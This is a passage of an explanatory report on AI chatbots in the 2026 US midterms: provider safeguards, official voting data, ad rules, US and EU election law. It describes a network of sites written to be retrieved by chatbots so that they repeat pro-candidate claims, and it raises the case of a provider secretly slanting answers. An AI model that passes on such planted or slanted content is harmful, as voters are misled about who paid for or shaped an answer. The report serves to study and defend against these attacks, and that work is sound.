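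*AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) describes threat reports as "a glimpse" of foreign tactics. They cover only operations that a company found and chose to publish. Clumsy operations are easier to find, so the published cases may make foreign influence look less effective than it is. OpenAI reported that China's plans for influence operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models run on the operators' own machines, which American providers cannot block by closing accounts.

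The reports also measure reach by counting engagement on social media, which doesn't show whether a chatbot later found the posts and repeated them. The accusation against James Talarico spread both on social media and through chatbots.

### Official voting information

Providers also try to replace unreliable web pages with official data. Their main partner is Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit that collects information such as polling places, early voting sites and deadlines from state and local election officials. The Associated Press supplies vote counts to ChatGPT and Google after the polls close.

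| Provider | Voting information | Results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Democracy Works data in ChatGPT's answers, with links to official sources | Associated Press, in the US and Brazil |
| Google | Democracy Works and government data in Search, AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app | Associated Press |
| Anthropic | At first a banner linking to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service; from late October, its data in Claude's answers | Live results |

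The change at Anthropic was an improvement. A banner appears beside an answer but doesn't correct it, so Claude could give a wrong deadline next to a link to the right one. Having the software put the official deadline into the text the model answers from makes a mistake less likely, though the model can still misread or misstate the date.

On October 20, OpenAI announced that its integration was live, but by then registration in Texas had closed and early voting had begun. Anthropic promised its own version for later that month. Some of the chatbots' poor performance in the autumn audits may therefore reflect the older systems, and only asking the same questions again could show how much the new data helped. OpenAI's integration works in several languages, so the new test should include the Spanish questions on which chatbots did worst.

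According to Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), the data cover only federal, state, county, municipal and school board elections that serve communities of more than 5,000 people. Someone in a village of 3,000 can still get information about a Senate election, but may find no official data on the village council election, the kind of contest that also gets the least press coverage.

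The data also mostly cover how to vote, so a chatbot asked which candidate has the better housing policy still relies on the open web.

Data partnerships are useful for election results because many web pages go out of date within minutes on election night. A chatbot that relied on search alone could repeat an early lead or a false claim of victory. Even accurate live counts are incomplete, and OpenAI notes that election officials remain the authority on certified results.

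According to its *Preventing Mis- and Disinformation* (2025), Democracy Works adds citations to its data that show when staff last updated the data. A chatbot that passed on this date would help voters notice old information. In Arizona, for instance, most models gave an outdated time limit for fixing a signature problem, and a voter who received a confident answer would have had no sign that it was out of date.

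Bernard found in June that Microsoft had not published new measures for this election cycle, although it had made promises before the previous one. In November, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, McQue reported. It was responding to an audit that found that one in four of Copilot's answers on voting was wrong or outdated. Repeating the audit would be the obvious way to check Microsoft's claim.

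### Advertising and images

OpenAI does not accept political ads in ChatGPT this election cycle. Google accepts election ads, but it verifies the advertisers and requires a "paid for by" notice, according to *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026). Google also requires advertisers to disclose synthetic or digitally altered content, and keeps the ads in a public archive.

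A ban gives voters simple protection against paid messages inside a chatbot, but it covers only space that the provider sells. Visigent's presentation offered paid placements on other websites that chatbots often cite. If a chatbot draws on such a page, the campaign's money has affected the answer even though no ad appears in it. The voter may have no way of knowing this unless the page names its sponsor and the chatbot repeats the name. In this respect, an ordinary Google election ad is more transparent than a sponsored article used by an ad-free chatbot.

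Both companies also limit election images. If a user asks ChatGPT for a picture of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, it now produces a cartoon instead of a realistic picture. This leaves room for satire while making the image harder to pass off as evidence. Google's plan promises limits on misleading election images. Claude doesn't generate images.

OpenAI and Google also add SynthID, an invisible watermark, to pictures made with their tools, and both let people check images for it. Bernard warns that a determined user can remove such marks. An image may also come from a tool that never adds a watermark, so a missing one doesn't prove that the picture is real.

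### Searching the web is not enough

Anthropic concluded from its search test that users asking about the midterms "are consistently routed to up-to-date information". The test doesn't establish this, because it measured whether Claude started a search, and a search can return an old page, a partisan page or an AI-written site with the wrong congressional district.

In April, Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of Anthropic's test questions. In an outside audit by de la Fuente and colleagues in June, only 64% of its English answers about voting rules were accurate and complete. The auditors chose different questions that were meant to be difficult, and they reached the model through the developer interface. Even so, how often a model searches is not a reliable measure of how often it answers well.

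The 5% to 8% of Anthropic's questions that didn't trigger a search could account for a disproportionate share of wrong answers, since answers without citations did especially badly in the June audit.

### A network of sites written for chatbots

In October 2026, the Israeli threat intelligence firm VisionHeight reported a network of websites that seemed to have been built for AI systems to read. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, describes sites with names such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". Each state had five or six sites, which posed as news outlets or opinion sites and cited one another. VisionHeight first counted 37 websites in six states and later found 460 pages covering at least 14 states.

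The pages repeated statements such as "Candidate X is the stronger choice" hundreds of times, changing them slightly for housing, taxes and other issues. Few people would read such text, but it closely matches a question like "Which candidate is better on housing?" The sites explicitly allowed access by AI companies' software, which many news sites block.

VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity had cited one of the sites, Tarheel State Report, as the first source for an answer. One citation proves that the method can work, but not that it worked often or changed any votes. The firm doesn't know who built the network. It also sells protection against such threats, so its account of the danger deserves some caution.

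None of the safeguards described so far would reliably stop this. The network didn't need a Perplexity account to get into Perplexity's answer, and it bought no ads there. Voting data from Democracy Works don't cover which candidate is better on housing. A model trained to refuse harmful requests would still answer the voter's question, because the question is harmless.

OpenAI's and Google's midterm plans and Anthropic's April update don't mention a specific defence against political GEO. Google comes closest to having one, because its AI products use the same ranking and anti-spam systems as its search engine, according to Bernard. Those systems might well catch hundreds of nearly identical sentences. They would be less likely to catch 200 well-written pages on a campaign's own website, and it isn't clear that Google should remove such pages, since voters benefit from knowing what a candidate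 proposes.

In its plan, OpenAI promises only to keep refining how web search finds helpful information. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief much less after The Washington Post contacted OpenAI, so providers can apparently reduce their reliance on a particular site within weeks, though in this case someone outside the company had to find the problem first.

Providers may have defences that they don't publicise. This secrecy is partly justified, because publishing detailed rules would help manipulators evade them. But providers could still publish results, such as how many political websites they had excluded from answers, how quickly they had done so after a warning, and how many honest sites they had excluded by mistake.

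### Evidence to request from a provider

An outside assessor should ask each provider for:

- **Misuse tests:** the prompts and grading rules, with separate counts of harmful requests granted and legitimate ones refused. The results should cover the current models, several languages, and both the public chatbot and the developer interface.
- **Repeated attempts:** the number of simulated influence operations, and how often the model gives in when an operator rewords a request and tries again.
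- **Detection:** the share of known violations that classifiers catch, and the share of innocent conversations they flag.
- **Enforcement:** the number of accounts restricted for election violations, with domestic campaigns counted separately from foreign operations.
- **Answer quality:** the share of election answers that are correct, complete and supported by the pages they cite, including answers about local candidates.
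- **Planted pages:** results from a controlled test in which the provider adds manipulated political pages to saved search results and measures how often they change the answer.
- **Changes during the campaign:** dated records of new models, system prompts and excluded websites, so that the assessor knows which version each result describes.

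## What the law requires of campaigns and chatbot providers

Unlike a provider's election rules, which bind only its customers, the law binds everyone. But American election law mainly regulates messages that someone pays to show people, and it barely covers pages written for software to read or answers that a chatbot writes itself. The European Union has broader rules, but two of the most relevant did not yet apply to chatbots in December 2026.

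US federal campaign rules cover only elections for Congress and the presidency. The AI texts in Wisconsin's court race, the pitch to Mike Minogue, and Dustin Lloyd's web page all concerned state offices, so they came under state law. Ace Parsi's texts, in a race for the US House, came under federal law.

### A campaign's chatbot texts a voter

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, requires a "paid for by" notice on many political messages. The FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers* lists among these messages mass mailings, phone banks that make more than 500 similar calls within 30 days, and mass emails from political committees, which include candidates' campaigns. It doesn't mention text messages. In 2002 the FEC allowed political ads sent as texts of up to 160 characters to omit the notice, treating them like bumper stickers, which don't need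 one.

These rules are hard to apply to a chatbot. The same starter text may reach a million people, but later replies differ each time, so it is unclear whether they would count as similar messages. A chatbot on a campaign's website is simpler. eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, the government's online text of the rule, requires a notice on all websites and "internet applications" that political committees offer to the public. The notice must identify who paid, but it need not disclose that the voter is talking to a machine.

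The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires a campaign to get a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial.

A campaign needs recipients' consent to text them with an autodialer. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Software that texts people from a list of registered voters usually doesn't use one. The Federal Communications Commission had decided in 2020 that a system isn't an autodialer if a person must send each text. This may be one reason a human usually sends a texting bot's first message.

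Some states go further. In California's state elections, mass texts must name the candidate and the office, according to *Candidate Committee Communications for their own Election* (2023), a chart from the state's campaign regulator, the FPPC. One permitted wording begins with the sender's name, which suggests it was written with human volunteers in mind.

California also passed a bot law in 2018. As enacted, it forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. A bot that clearly identifies itself as a bot complies. The law defines "online" in terms of websites and applications, so it may not cover ordinary text messages.

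### A campaign pays a website to carry its content

Federal law is clearest about paid placement. *Public communication*, the eCFR definition that determines which messages need a notice, exempts most internet content but covers political advertising "placed or promoted for a fee" on another person's website, device, application or advertising platform. If a campaign for Congress pays a news site to publish an article about its housing plan, the article needs a notice that readers can see without clicking on anything. There is no exemption for pages meant mainly for chatbots.

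Promoting a post online requires a notice only if the campaign pays the website or platform to promote it. When the FEC adopted the wording on promotion in January 2024, it explained that the rule does not apply when a campaign pays an individual to create or share political content. A federal campaign therefore needs a notice if it pays Reddit to promote a post, but not if it pays a Reddit user to write the same post. Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) calls this exemption a loophole.

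California's rules for state races are stricter on this point. If a committee pays someone to post an ad from another social media account, the post must tag or link to the committee, according to the FPPC's *Candidate Committee Communications for their own Election* (2022).

Companies and individuals that aren't political committees must put a federal notice on a paid placement only if it expressly calls for a candidate's election or defeat, or asks for contributions. A paid article that merely compares two housing plans might not need one.

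The rule would probably also apply to an ad inside a chatbot's answer. The FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022) notes that the commission had counted paid search results as advertising since 2006. It also names virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa among the technologies that led the commission to update the definition.

### How the notice disappears

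Suppose a campaign pays a housing website to publish an article that ends with "Paid for by Rivera for Congress". A voter asks a chatbot which candidate has the better housing plan. The chatbot's software finds the article and copies the passages that best match the question. The notice isn't about housing, so it may not be copied. Even if it is, the model may leave it out of its summary. The voter may then read that Rivera has the more detailed proposal, and see a link to the housing website, without being told that the campaign paid for the article.

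Nobody has broken the disclaimer rule, because the campaign put a clear notice on the article and the provider received no payment for its answer. The voter has to open the link to see the notice, and many won't. During the FEC's rulemaking, one commenter said that less than 1% of people click on links in ads, though people may click on citations in a chatbot's answer more often.

One of two proposals that FEC commissioners published in 2019 was broader than the current definition. It would have covered content produced for a fee, including when someone later shared it on another website or platform. The current definition includes neither provision. Even the broader wording might not have covered a chatbot's answers, because a chatbot usually writes new sentences instead of sharing the original content.

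### A campaign rewrites its own site

A campaign is allowed to rewrite its website to suit chatbots. A federal campaign's site must carry a notice anyway, and rewriting the pages adds no further legal requirement. One commenter wanted the FEC to require a notice when content cost money to produce, even if posting it was free, but the FEC chose to regulate only paid placement on services that someone else controls.

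The gap is larger for websites that no political committee runs. If a private individual builds a site that promotes one candidate to chatbots, the disclaimer rule doesn't apply, because the individual hasn't paid to place anything on another person's site.

Whether the network of sites that VisionHeight discovered needed notices therefore depends on who was behind it. A political committee would have had to put a notice on every site. A group formed mainly to influence federal elections generally has to register as a committee once it spends more than $1,000 in a year. If a foreign national paid for the sites to influence the election, the spending itself was illegal. But nobody knows who built the sites, so these distinctions are of little use to voters.

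### A provider's chatbot recommends a candidate

The federal disclaimer rule doesn't apply if Claude advises someone to vote for a particular House candidate, because the answer appears on Anthropic's own service and nobody has paid to put it there.

If a campaign paid for a chatbot's recommendation, the recommendation would need a notice. A provider that slanted its chatbot's answers under an agreement with a campaign could be making an illegal corporate contribution. A provider acting alone has much more freedom, because the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that corporations may spend their own money independently to support candidates. Secretly instructing a chatbot to favour one side might therefore be legal under campaign finance law, though the company might have to report the spending. It could still break consumer protection law if the company had promised customers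 neutral answers.

### Laws on deceptive election media

More than half the states have passed laws on deceptive or AI-generated election media, mostly aimed at fake pictures, audio and video. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws. The judge found that the first, which banned the distribution of certain deceptive election content, violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The second, which required large platforms to block or label such content, conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

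A federal appeals court, by contrast, declined to block Minnesota's law in 2025. It ruled on procedural grounds, so the decision did not settle whether such laws are constitutional.

Requiring a label interferes less with speech than banning the content. California requires some electronic ads to show the words "Artificial Intelligence" above the line that names who paid, according to the FPPC's *All Non-Independent Expenditure Ads by Candidates and Political Party Committees*.

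A Senate bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213), would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money, according to The Lobby News' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*. LegiScan's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* shows that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on March 31, 2025, and lists no later action. OpenAI still described it as a proposal in October 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

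The bill would apply to videos like the one making the fake accusation against James Talarico, but not to the written answers in which Gemini and Copilot repeated it. A Russian operation would also have little reason to obey the bill. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists another pending bill, which would require disclosure in AI robocalls.

### A commission that could not act

The FEC could not enforce its rules during the midterms because it needs four commissioners to issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement, and it has had fewer since spring 2025. Only two remained in early December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The Senate was expected to confirm two more on December 7, according to a report that morning (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

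The law remained in force throughout. Garrett (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, explains that a restored commission can enforce it and that the Justice Department can prosecute criminal violations in the meantime. The FEC has a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of which are approaching the five-year limit for civil penalties. Under that limit, the FEC would have until 2031 to pursue a violation from the 2026 campaign. But a campaign unsure whether its AI texts needed a notice could not get an official opinion in time.

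### What applies in the European Union

| EU rule | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political advertising regulation | Labels on political ads and limits on targeting | Has applied since October 10, 2025 |
| AI Act's high-risk rules | AI systems intended to influence votes | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
| Digital Services Act's extra duties for ChatGPT | Risks to elections, among others | OpenAI must comply by January 2027 |

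The political advertising regulation requires a label that marks an ad as political, names its sponsor and identifies the election it relates to. If a party pays a website to carry an article for chatbots to read, the article needs this label. The duty falls mainly on businesses that sell advertising services, so it probably doesn't extend to a party that rewrites its own site. A chatbot can also leave the label out of its answer, just as it can leave out an American notice.

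The AI Act's high-risk category covers systems "intended to be used for influencing" an election or how people vote. That includes a campaign bot built to win votes, but probably not a general chatbot that recommends a party when asked, because its provider built it for other purposes. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed them by 16 months, according to the National Law Review (2026). The Act also set August 2, 2026 as the start date for a separate duty to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. For now, that duty is more relevant to a campaign's texting bot than the high-risk rules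 are.

The Digital Services Act may be the law that most affects general chatbots. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to get this status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The status applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU (European Commission, 2026, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to elections.

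The Act could require OpenAI to examine whether planted web pages or a slant in the model is affecting ChatGPT's answers to many voters. No American rule described here requires such an examination. The Act doesn't ban ChatGPT from recommending a party, and one wrong answer wouldn't necessarily violate it.

How much ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) will achieve is uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect supervision over the coming months to settle many of the open questions. One is how the duties apply to answers ChatGPT writes without searching the web, since it was designated as a search engine.

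### The Dutch regulator's warning

Shortly before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned voters about chatbots' advice. It called the chatbots "unreliable and clearly biased", according to RTÉ's *Do not ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog*. The warning did not ban chatbots from giving voting advice.

The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that the CDA and three other parties almost never came first in the authority's test, even for voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly. D66, which went on to win the most votes in the election, barely appeared either.

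### The dispute over more disclosure

Supporters of more disclosure argue that voters can't judge a political message properly without knowing who paid for it. Campaign Legal Center's petition asks the FEC to require notices on political posts by paid influencers. Campaigns already report their spending, but they often pay through an agency, so the reports don't show who the agency paid. For example, the Biden and Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million to one influencer marketing firm, but the public can't link that money to particular posts. The same problem arises when a consultant pays people to write web pages or Reddit comments for chatbots to find.

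Opponents argue that such rules discourage lawful speech, especially by people without lawyers. Center for Competitive Politics' *CCP Comments to FEC Notice 2016-13* (2016) urged the FEC to "tread lightly" online. The center's founder, former FEC chairman Brad Smith, later criticised a draft rule as too unclear for speakers who can't afford legal advice, according to Axios' *FEC scales back digital ad transparency rule after backlash* (2022). The draft would have covered messages "promoted for a fee", and critics feared that a fee could include the wages of a nonprofit's own staff, according to Wiley Rein's *FEC Adopts New Rules for Internet Communications and Candidate Salaries*. The FEC dropped the phrase in 2022 and brought it back in 2024 with the narrow definition now in force.

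The objection is strong against a rule covering everything written with chatbots in mind, since such a rule could apply to a volunteer's blog. It is weaker against requiring a notice on content that a campaign has paid someone else to publish, because the campaign knows about the payment and can write the notice in one line.

More notices on web pages would do little for chatbot users unless chatbots passed them on. A law could require providers to name the sponsor whenever a chatbot uses a page with a "paid for by" notice. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, but the law would probably face a First Amendment challenge because it would compel providers to include particular words in their answers. It would also do nothing about pages whose sponsors omit a required notice, and voters might wrongly assume that an answer without a notice contains no paid material.
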